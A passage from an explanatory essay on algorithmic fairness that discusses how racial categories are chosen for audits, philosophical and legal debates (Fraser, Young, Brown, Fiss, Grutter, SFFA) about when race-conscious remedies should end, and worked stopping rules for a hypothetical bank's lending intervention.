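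They propose a counterpart to demographic parity called Social Determinant Parity, which compares outcomes between places with different levels of deprivation. The invented bank could compare its approval rates in deprived and prosperous neighbourhoods. But if "deprived" means the lowest-ranked fifth of neighbourhoods, a neighbourhood that improves enough will leave the group. Researchers would again have to choose between fixed and moving membership, this time for places instead of people.

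### Replacing categories with traits

In *The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise*, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) call on machine learning researchers to stop using fixed racial categories. They argue that these categories come mostly from the United States and fit other places badly, especially Europe, where official race categories are uncommon. The categories also hide the experiences of people of mixed race and encourage the belief that race is biological.

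Doh and colleagues would replace racial categories with whichever traits lead to discrimination in a given setting, such as skin tone, facial features, language or nationality. Researchers would choose the traits with experts and the people affected. Auditors of the Dutch student grants, for example, compared students by their family's origins, which fit the case better than an American list of races would have.

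Most of these traits can outlast a disadvantage. If a speech recogniser starts to understand a regional accent, people will still speak with that accent, so researchers can still test the recogniser on them as a group. Traits also vary in how closely they track disadvantage. In Rose's wage study, for example, the controls greatly reduced the difference in how Black and white workers sounded but hardly reduced the difference in skin shade, a contrast that a single race column would not have shown.

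But measuring traits also has problems. Hanna and colleagues support using skin tone to test facial analysis, which can respond only to what a camera records, but they warn against equating race with appearance. Measuring faces to sort people also has a history in scientific racism. And testing traits separately can miss what they have in common. An employer who dislikes Black applicants may react to one person's skin, another's surname and a third's accent, and the three tests might each find only a small effect.

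Splitting race into several traits also produces smaller groups, which makes estimates less precise. If a bank approves 12 of 20 applicants in a group, the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from about 40 to 80 per cent, but if it approves 300 of 500, the range is only about 56 to 64 per cent. Ferrara, who contrasts statistical and structural approaches to fairness, proposes statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and show when it is too small to support any conclusion. Ferrara uses "structural" for the networks and rankings that connect people, and does not compare ways of measuring race.

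### Explaining the choice of categories

Under other proposals, researchers would choose their own measure but explain the choice. Abdu and colleagues want researchers to state in every paper why its racial schema is relevant to the setting under study, whatever other reasons they give. They think readers need this explanation to evaluate the work, know where it applies and see whose interests the categories serve. They also want reviewers and funders to ask whether a fairness intervention rests on a meaningful understanding of race.

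They quote a good example from a 2018 study of facial analysis by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who chose skin type partly because default camera settings suit lighter skin. This reason explains how the trait leads to the harm. It also avoids the paradox, because a manufacturer can change a camera's settings without changing anybody's skin. The reason "we compare disadvantaged with advantaged groups" neither explains how the trait leads to the harm nor avoids the paradox.

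Mickel turned this kind of demand into CIRCSheets, a questionnaire that people fill in when they build or use a dataset or model. It has sections on the categories, how people are placed in them, the cultural setting, people with more than one race or ethnicity, and the developers' backgrounds. Its questions include who decides a person's category and whether the categories could hide anyone.

When Mickel filled it in for the COMPAS data, many of the answers were "unclear", including how people of more than one race were classified. People of Middle Eastern descent were probably listed as Caucasian, so nobody can use the data to check for bias against them.

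Mickel also tested whether the choice of categories affects a model. She trained six versions of a simple model to predict reoffending, each on a different selection of the groups in the COMPAS data. None used race to make predictions. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, between 67.4 and 68.0 per cent. But among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly predicted to do so ranged from 34.8 per cent, when the model was trained on white and Hispanic defendants, to 41.6 per cent, when it was trained on Black and Hispanic defendants.

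The experiment mainly shows that leaving groups out of the training data matters. It shows less about the effect of relabelling the same people. Every version was 100 per cent accurate for Asian and Native American defendants, probably because the test data contained very few of them.

CIRCSheets has no question about whether a category depends on disadvantage. Adding the question "If the intervention succeeded, would the same people still belong to this group?" would cover this.

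### How much of a racial gap do class and area explain?

Researchers could use measures of class or area and drop the race column if those measures accounted for nearly all racial gaps. *Neighborhood Deprivation and Racial Disparities in Heart Failure Outcomes* suggests that one popular measure accounts for much less. Within a year, 28.96 per cent of Black patients and 23.05 per cent of white patients had returned to hospital, a gap of 5.9 points. The study estimated that if Black patients lived in neighbourhoods with the same range of deprivation scores as white patients' neighbourhoods, the rate for Black patients would fall to 27.78 per cent, closing only about a fifth of the gap.

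The remaining four fifths need not all be due to race, because people in the same neighbourhood are not equally well off. Vintimilla, Hall and O'Bryant (2025), in *Characterization of Hispanic, African American, and non‐Hispanic White individuals*, cite earlier research showing that white residents of deprived American neighbourhoods are better off than their Black and Hispanic neighbours. *Differential Associations Between Family Socioeconomic Position and Neighborhood Economic Conditions Versus Safety* found that Black children had lower family incomes and lived in more deprived neighbourhoods than white children. Measuring only neighbourhood deprivation would therefore leave out part of the class difference.

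The size of the area matters too. *Validity of geographic-level social determinant of health metrics in pancreatic neuroendocrine tumors* compared the places where 179 Black and white patients lived, using three sizes of area:

| Size of area | Median household income, Black patients' areas | Median household income, white patients' areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | $33,700 | $52,800 | $19,100 |
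| Postcode area | $34,400 | $47,300 | $12,900 |
| County | $45,000 | $45,600 | $600 |

The patients are the same in every row, but the difference almost disappears at the county level. A hospital that adjusted its services by county income would give Black patients hardly any extra help.

Researchers can recover more from data on individuals. In Rose's study, the controls accounted for most of the wage gap. For other outcomes, a gap remains even among people in similar circumstances, as Chetty and colleagues found for Black and white boys from the same block.

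An audit by income alone can miss most of such a gap. Suppose 50 of the invented bank's 100 Black applicants have low incomes, compared with 20 of its 100 white applicants. The bank approves 60 per cent of Black applicants and 70 per cent of white applicants at every income level.

| | Applicants | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 70 | 44 | 63% |
| Higher income | 130 | 86 | 66% |
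| Black | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| White | 100 | 70 | 70% |

The gap in approval rates is three points between income groups and ten points between racial groups. The income gap exists only because more of the low-income applicants are Black. Equalising approval rates by income would do little for the Black applicants whom the bank treats worse than white applicants with the same income.

### Can the split be clean?

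Part of racial disadvantage is not recorded as a separate variable. When officers stop a driver because she looks Black, her income and her neighbourhood's deprivation score stay the same. A researcher can detect the harm only by comparing drivers whom officers perceive as belonging to different races, as in the table of police stops. Anyone who measures S without M will therefore miss the part of S that is specifically racial.

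M can also change when S changes. *What Race Am I?* studied how Latinx adults in the United States classify themselves. Those of low social and economic status had 67 per cent higher odds of choosing "another race" over "white" than those of high status. For example, if half of the high-status group chose "another race" and half chose "white", about 63 per cent of the low-status group would choose "another race".

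The same study found no significant link between status and choosing "Black" over "white". This suggests that some racial boundaries depend more on class than others do, at least when people report their own race. A study that compares Black and white Americans can probably separate M from S better than one that compares Latinx people who choose "white" with those who choose "another race".

Researchers do not need to settle the philosophical dispute about race first. Haslanger and Hardimon would disagree about whether the M column records race, but either could use it to test whether people with different racial marks still have different levels of disadvantage. If those levels were equal, both groups would still exist, so the contradiction does not arise.

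In a long study, researchers could check whether one column affects the other by recording M at the beginning and again at the end. They could then report the gap for both the original and the current groups, as some education researchers want separate results for current and former English learners. If the two gaps differed, as they did in the example with ten incomes, the difference would show how much of the apparent change came from people moving between groups.

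## When would such an intervention be finished

A bank that recorded race and disadvantage in separate columns could follow a racial gap for years without losing track of anyone. It would still have to decide when to stop correcting the gap, and that depends on what the correction is for. Political philosophers argued about this long before anyone tested an algorithm for fairness.

### Fraser's dilemma

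In *From Redistribution to Recognition*, the philosopher Nancy Fraser (1995) described two kinds of injustice that seem to need opposite treatment. Economic injustice includes exploitation and exclusion from decent work. Its remedy is redistribution, her word for any change that makes the economy more equal, from income transfers to a new division of labour. Cultural injustice includes contempt, invisibility and having to live by norms that suit somebody else. Its remedy is recognition, such as greater respect for a despised group.

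Her example of a purely economic group is the working class, as orthodox Marxists understand it. Workers are a class only because of their position in the economy, so ending the injustice would end the class. Her example of a purely cultural group is gay people. She assumes, for the sake of argument, that they suffer mainly from contempt for their sexuality, so they need other people to respect the group and would gain nothing from dissolving it.

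Race sorts people into well-paid and badly paid work, and it also exposes some of them to contempt. Fraser says redistribution would "put 'race' out of business", whereas recognition would affirm what is distinctive about each group. Anti-racists need both, and she asks how they can pursue both at once.

The working class is a clear case of what Abdu and colleagues noticed in fairness research, since only its disadvantage sets it apart. Fraser sees no contradiction in this case, because Marxists want an economy without classes rather than equal classes of workers and capitalists. She writes that if race were only an economic division, justice would require abolishing it. In her account, the difficulty arises because race is also a cultural identity that many people want others to respect.

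### Two kinds of remedy for one lender

Fraser tries to soften the dilemma by also dividing remedies into affirmative and transformative ones. An affirmative remedy, such as affirmative action, corrects an unequal result but leaves in place the arrangements that produced it. A transformative remedy changes those arrangements, though it may do so gradually.

The invented bank can illustrate both, though she was not writing about algorithms. Of 100 applicants in each group, 60 in group 0 and 40 in group 1 would repay. Suppose the rates differ because people in group 1 have less savings to live on if they lose a job.

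| | Affirmative remedy | Transformative remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | The bank lowers the cut-off score for group 1 until it approves 60 per cent of each group | A public insurer covers repayments for any borrower who loses a job |
| Recognition | The bank accepts membership of group 1's traditional savings clubs as evidence of reliability | The bank asks all applicants how they save, and treats no community's method as the normal one |

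The lower cut-off works at once. But if next year's applicants from group 1 have no more savings than this year's, the bank will need it again. After ten such years it would have approved 200 extra people, and the case for the lower cut-off would be as strong as it was at the start. Fraser thinks that endless corrections of this kind do political harm and can create a cultural injustice while remedying an economic one. The group they help comes to look as if it always needs more, and eventually as if it were privileged, and other people resent it.

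Suppose the insurance raises the number who would repay to 65 in group 0 and 57 in group 1. A bank with perfect foresight would then have a gap of 8 points instead of 20, without any rule that mentioned race. The insurance would also help people in group 0 who have no savings. Fraser prefers remedies like this because they make group membership matter less. She recommends combining socialism, or a strong form of social democracy, with a culture in which racial categories are looser.

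No bank can set up a public insurer by itself, and 8 points of the gap remain in the example. Fraser also concedes that her programme is remote from how most people of colour now see their interests and identities. She quotes Ted Koditschek's comment that people attacked through a racial category can hardly help embracing it as a source of pride.

Fraser's supporters and opponents could both accept affirmative action as a temporary step towards a society in which race does not matter. Fraser finds no formal contradiction in that plan but doubts that it would work in practice. Her doubt is about cause and effect, and her essay supports it with an argument about resentment but gives no evidence of that resentment.

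The political theorist Iris Marion Young replied in *Unruly Categories* (1997) that Fraser had found "contradiction where none exists". In Young's view, most movements seek recognition as a means to economic and political equality. For example, African Americans who support schools built around Black culture mostly expect these schools to give pupils skills and confidence. Affirming a culture can also weaken the belief that races are natural kinds, because it draws attention to a people's history and institutions.

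Fraser answered that she had not invented the split, and pointed to a march of a million Black men on Washington that had made no social or economic demands. Fraser and Young both had real examples, but neither tried to count how common each kind of movement was. If Young is right, though, the political demand for recognition would naturally end once people had the equality it serves. They could still keep the culture for its own sake.

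Fraser later changed her account of recognition to avoid reification, which here means hardening group identities by demanding respect for them. In *Rethinking Recognition* (2000), she proposed recognizing each person's standing as a full partner in social life, rather than the group's identity. That goal can be reached even if there are no longer two groups, much like the aim that nobody should have a lower status because of a racial label.

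### Can people come to need the injury?

In *Wounded Attachments*, the political theorist Wendy Brown (1995) worried that success might threaten the identities of the people it was meant to help. She drew on Friedrich Nietzsche's idea of *ressentiment*, the moralising revenge of people who lack power. Someone who cannot undo an injury may find relief in blaming others for it and in being morally superior to them. Brown writes that an identity built on this relief becomes "invested in its own subjection" and requires continued exclusion to exist.

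Brown's argument resembles the paradox, but it concerns what people want rather than how a researcher defines a group. A researcher can easily change a definition. If Brown is right, though, members of a group might resist a remedy, or fail to notice that it had worked, because their history of suffering is part of who they are.

One of Brown's examples is an antidiscrimination law that groups in Santa Cruz, California, proposed in the early 1990s. The draft listed sexual orientation, race, height, weight, personal appearance and many other traits. Brown objected that it turned differences produced by power into plain facts about individuals, and treated a Black job applicant, an obese woman and a white youth with fuchsia hair as equivalent cases. Fairness papers do something similar when they use the variable A to stand for race, gender or age.

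Brown says she is not judging the general worth of identity politics. She interprets a political culture through Nietzsche and does not say how many people have such an attachment. A later chapter with nearly the same title, *Wounded Attachments* (2020), criticises this use of Nietzsche for treating hierarchy as natural and failing to side explicitly with the oppressed.

A more ordinary version of the worry applies to organisations. A bank's fairness team may depend on the gap for its budget, while the bank's managers may want to announce as soon as possible that the gap has closed. Both have a reason to put off defining the finishing point until they know which definition suits them.

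### Fiss and the specially disadvantaged group

In *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976), the legal scholar Owen Fiss proposed a principle with a finishing point. The clause, part of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, forbids a state to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Young explains in *Status Inequality and Social Groups* that Fiss thought the clause should protect equality of status. He rejected the usual reading, that it forbids discrimination as a matter of form or procedure. Under his principle, according to *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction*, courts would strike down laws that harm the status of a disadvantaged group.

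For Fiss, a specially disadvantaged group is a social group that has been subordinate for a very long time and whose political power is severely limited. A social group, in his sense, keeps its identity while its members change, and its members' well-being is tied to the group's.

A group would therefore lose its special protection if its subordination ended and it gained normal political power. It could still be a group, because being a social group is a separate condition. Fiss's principle avoids the paradox because he uses disadvantage to decide which groups the law should protect, not to define the groups. A fairness researcher could do the same by writing "we compare Black and white applicants, and we correct the gap because Black Americans are subordinate" instead of "we compare the disadvantaged with the advantaged".

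In *First Class*, Aleinikoff credits Fiss with explaining why courts should judge a race-conscious policy that helps a subordinated group differently from one that harms it. He also reports the critics' main objection, that it is hard to identify the groups that qualify under the theory. Their doubtful cases include elderly people, disabled people, gay people and the poor.

The finishing point is vague in the same way. Fiss gave no figure for how long a group must have been subordinate, and a group might gain political power decades before it gained wealth. Somebody would have to decide when enough had changed, and people who benefit from the old ranking might claim too early that it had.

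### Equal protection for every race

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a written test for police applicants in Washington, D.C., did not violate the Constitution merely because Black applicants had failed it far more often than white applicants. *Racial Justice in the Age of Diversity* explains that a violation requires a racially discriminatory purpose. In later cases, the Court also decided that a government needs an exceptionally strong justification for treating people differently by race, whichever race benefits.

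This kind of protection never expires, because it does not depend on who is subordinate. A white applicant has it today and would still have it in a society without racial inequality. Only exceptions to the rule raise the question of when to stop, and the Court has been strict on that point.

In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed the University of Michigan's law school to consider applicants' race in order to have a diverse student body. The Court said that such policies must be limited in time, and expected them to be unnecessary in 25 years. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that 25 years had passed since the Court first approved the use of race for this purpose, and used the same interval for the future. She did not base the figure on a forecast of test scores or applications.

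Five years before the 2028 date, the Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) against the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, partly because they had no logical end point. Harvard said it would stop considering race once it could achieve meaningful diversity without doing so. The majority replied that Harvard would be judging this by the racial make-up of its classes, and that balancing classes by race is unconstitutional. It also said that a court could not tell when students had received enough of the educational benefits of diversity.

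If designers state the finishing point as a share for each race, it looks like a quota, but if they state it more loosely, nobody can measure it. The decision left open a narrower remedy for specific, identified past discrimination that broke the law. That remedy can end when the people responsible have repaired the wrong.

*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) applied similar reasoning to employment. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had passed her over for a lesbian colleague and then replaced her with a gay man. Because she belonged to a majority group, lower courts had required her to produce extra evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement because the Civil Rights Act protects individuals and does not distinguish between majority and minority groups.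 Fiss's principle, by contrast, depends on that kind of distinction.

The doctrine of disparate impact, a separate part of American law, has been more useful to fairness researchers. It can make an employer liable for a rule that looks neutral but excludes one group much more often, if the employer cannot justify the rule. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this doctrine, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The order could not repeal the doctrine in employment law, because Congress wrote it into a statute in 1991. Still, these changes show that official efforts to close a gap can stop for reasons unrelated to whether it has closed.

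### Is a race-aware algorithm affirmative action?

The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that not every use of racial data is affirmative action. If it were, most fairness interventions in the United States would need the kind of justification that Harvard failed to give. Building a model involves many choices, and a designer can take race into account in some of them without discriminating against anyone. She thinks courts should first ask whether a particular step discriminates, and consider whether affirmative action law permits it only if it does.

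Suppose the invented bank uses its race column to discover that its repayment records are less complete for group 1, and then collects better records for everybody. The bank has used race to find the fault, but no applicant's race affects the decision on her loan. Lowering the cut-off for group 1 is different, because two applicants with the same score could then get different decisions depending on their race. An American lender that did this would probably be breaking the law, even if it had a good plan for stopping.

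Kim wrote before the Harvard decision. That decision makes her distinction more important to designers, but a court is less certain to accept it. Her strongest point is that the original model was never neutral. If the bank's records were worse for group 1, correcting them takes away nothing that group 0 was entitled to.

*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts and colleagues, 2024) makes a parallel argument about European Union law, where such measures are known as positive action. The EU's Court of Justice allows positive action but interprets the permission strictly. Weerts and colleagues argue that many fairness interventions are better understood as ways of preventing discrimination, so they should not have to meet this strict test.

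The Court of Justice has also accepted a rule with a built-in end point. In *Marschall* (1997), it allowed a German law to give women priority for promotion over equally qualified men wherever women were in the minority at that grade, provided that the employer also considered each man's individual circumstances. The priority ended when women were no longer outnumbered, which is the sort of numerical end point that the American court rejected for race. But a rule like this can start and stop with small changes in staff. If women hold 49 of 100 posts, appointing one more woman may end the priority, and it may return if a woman resigns.

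### Why a closed gap is weak evidence

Such rules treat an intervention as finished when the numbers are equal. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that equal numbers are a poor guide to what to do. They compare most fairness research to ideal theory in political philosophy, which starts by imagining a perfectly just world. A researcher assumes that groups in that world would have equal results, measures how far the real results are from equality, and adjusts the model to close the gap.

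The size of a gap from demographic parity does not reveal its cause. American universities have such a gap between Asian and white students, and another between Black and white students. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that Asian students are well represented despite a history of discrimination, whereas discrimination helped to produce the under-representation of Black students. A fairness measure that ignores which group is which treats the two gaps as the same problem.

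Closing a gap can also do harm. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. A method had to admit men and women at equal rates without using an applicant's sex when it made decisions. It did this by favouring applicants in subfields that women more often choose, such as human-computer interaction. Overall parity improved, but women who applied in male-dominated subfields, such as machine learning, were worse off than before.

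Parity can coexist with injustice to everyone, so reaching it is not enough to call an intervention finished. For example, a judge who refuses parole to all prisoners without reading their files treats every race alike.

Fazelpour and Lipton recommend starting from a real complaint. Researchers would find out what causes the problem, who is responsible for it and what a proposed change would do over time. They would treat an ideal such as demographic parity as a hypothesis about what might help, and drop it if it did not help. The invented bank, for example, controls only its own decisions. If poor schools and low wages explain most of the gap, the bank cannot close it alone, and may have met its responsibility while part of the gap remains.

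This is sound advice about where to look, but Fazelpour and Lipton offer no procedure for dividing responsibility among a bank, a school and an employer. They expect people to decide that case by case. They also accept that measures of disparity are useful as warnings, so a bank should keep measuring the gap even though it can't decide what to do from that number alone.

### What do people think of algorithms that favour marginalised groups?

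Fraser predicted that repeated help for one group would cause resentment. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) provides some related evidence from two experiments in the United States. In one, 598 people read about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interviews. In the other, 595 people read about an algorithm that recommends which defendants to release on bail.

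Each participant read a description of one of four versions of an algorithm. An "affirmative" algorithm favoured members of historically marginalised groups over similar people, a "discriminatory" one favoured historically privileged groups, and a "fair" one treated similar people alike. The fourth description did not mention groups. None of the descriptions used these three labels or named a race or gender. Some participants also read that the field was systematically unjust, some only rated the field's fairness, and the rest did neither. Everyone then rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, and said how much they trusted and supported it.

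In both experiments, people rated the fair algorithm above the affirmative and discriminatory ones. For hiring, they preferred the affirmative algorithm to the discriminatory one, but for bail they rated the two about equally badly. The version people read accounted for a fairly large share of the differences in their fairness ratings, about 19 per cent for hiring and 24 per cent for bail, after setting aside the other experimental factors.

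Participants who were more liberal trusted and supported the affirmative hiring algorithm more, but politics had no clear link with views of the affirmative bail algorithm. Participants who were not white rated the affirmative bail algorithm more favourably than white participants did, with no such difference for hiring. These effects were small, accounting for about 2 or 3 per cent of the variation by the same measure.

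Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree because they have different beliefs about who is marginalised. When asked to name marginalised groups, 82 per cent of participants mentioned racial minorities, 23 per cent mentioned a gender group, usually women, and 16 per cent mentioned people with low incomes. Liberals were more likely to name several of these groups. That fits the explanation but does not prove it, because other differences between liberals and conservatives could produce the same pattern.

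Telling people that hiring or bail was systematically unjust had no detectable effect on their ratings of any algorithm. A designer therefore cannot expect to win over opponents with a paragraph about this injustice. The sample was about two-thirds white and leaned slightly liberal, and the algorithms were imaginary, so the results are only a rough guide to how people would react to a real programme.

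The study supports only part of Fraser's prediction. Many people object to favouring a group even once, but the experiments did not test whether objections grow when the help continues for years. None of the descriptions included an end point for the preference. An experiment that added "until the gap has closed" or "for five years" to the descriptions could show whether a stopping rule makes such algorithms more acceptable.

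### Stopping rules to state in advance

A designer can write a stopping rule before anyone knows the results. The simplest is to stop when the gap has closed, but the bank has to measure the right gap. Suppose it keeps lowering the cut-off for group 1 until it approves equal shares of both groups, while differences in savings slowly shrink:

| | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, approved | 60% | 60% | 60% |
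| Group 1, approved with the lower cut-off | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Group 1, approved if everyone had the same cut-off | 40% | 50% | 58% |

The lower cut-off makes the gap in actual decisions zero from the first day. The last row shows whether the bank still needs the lower cut-off. The bank can calculate this row each year by running the ordinary rule on the same applicants without acting on the results.

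The rule should also allow for chance. With 100 applicants in each group, the margin of error on a gap of 2 points is about 14 points either way, so the figure for year 10 would be very weak evidence. With 10,000 in each group, the margin is about 1.4 points. A workable rule might be to stop when the gap under equal cut-offs, including its margin of error, has stayed below 5 points for three years. To avoid the instability of the German promotion rule, the bank could restart only if the gap rose above 10 points.

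The rule also needs a criterion for membership that a loan does not change, so that borrowers who prosper stay in their group.

A fixed date is easier to check, but reaching it is no evidence that the problem is over. It works better as a deadline for review, after which the intervention ends unless someone justifies renewing it. The designer can also state how fast the gap should close. At 2 points a year, a gap of 20 points should be about 10 after five years. If it is still 20, the bank has reason to think the intervention is correcting results without affecting their cause, as Fraser feared.

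Some interventions can end when the cause they address is gone. A bank repairing incomplete records for group 1 can stop when the records are equally complete for both groups, even if approval rates still differ. This rule suits the approach Fazelpour and Lipton recommend, and it does not require the bank to set a target share for each race. But a bank could choose a cause that is cheap to fix and ignore more important ones, so someone outside the bank should review the choice.

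The designer also needs a rule for ending the intervention early if it causes harm. Suppose most of the 20 extra borrowers from group 1 default each year. They will have debts and damaged credit records, and may find it harder to borrow than if the bank had refused them. The bank could decide in advance to end the lower cut-off and look for another remedy if, say, more than a quarter of these borrowers default.

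A bank can't use any of these rules to determine that racial subordination has ended, since Black Americans could still be a specially disadvantaged group by Fiss's test after the bank's own gap had closed. The bank should therefore keep its race column after it stops the intervention, to check whether the gap comes back.
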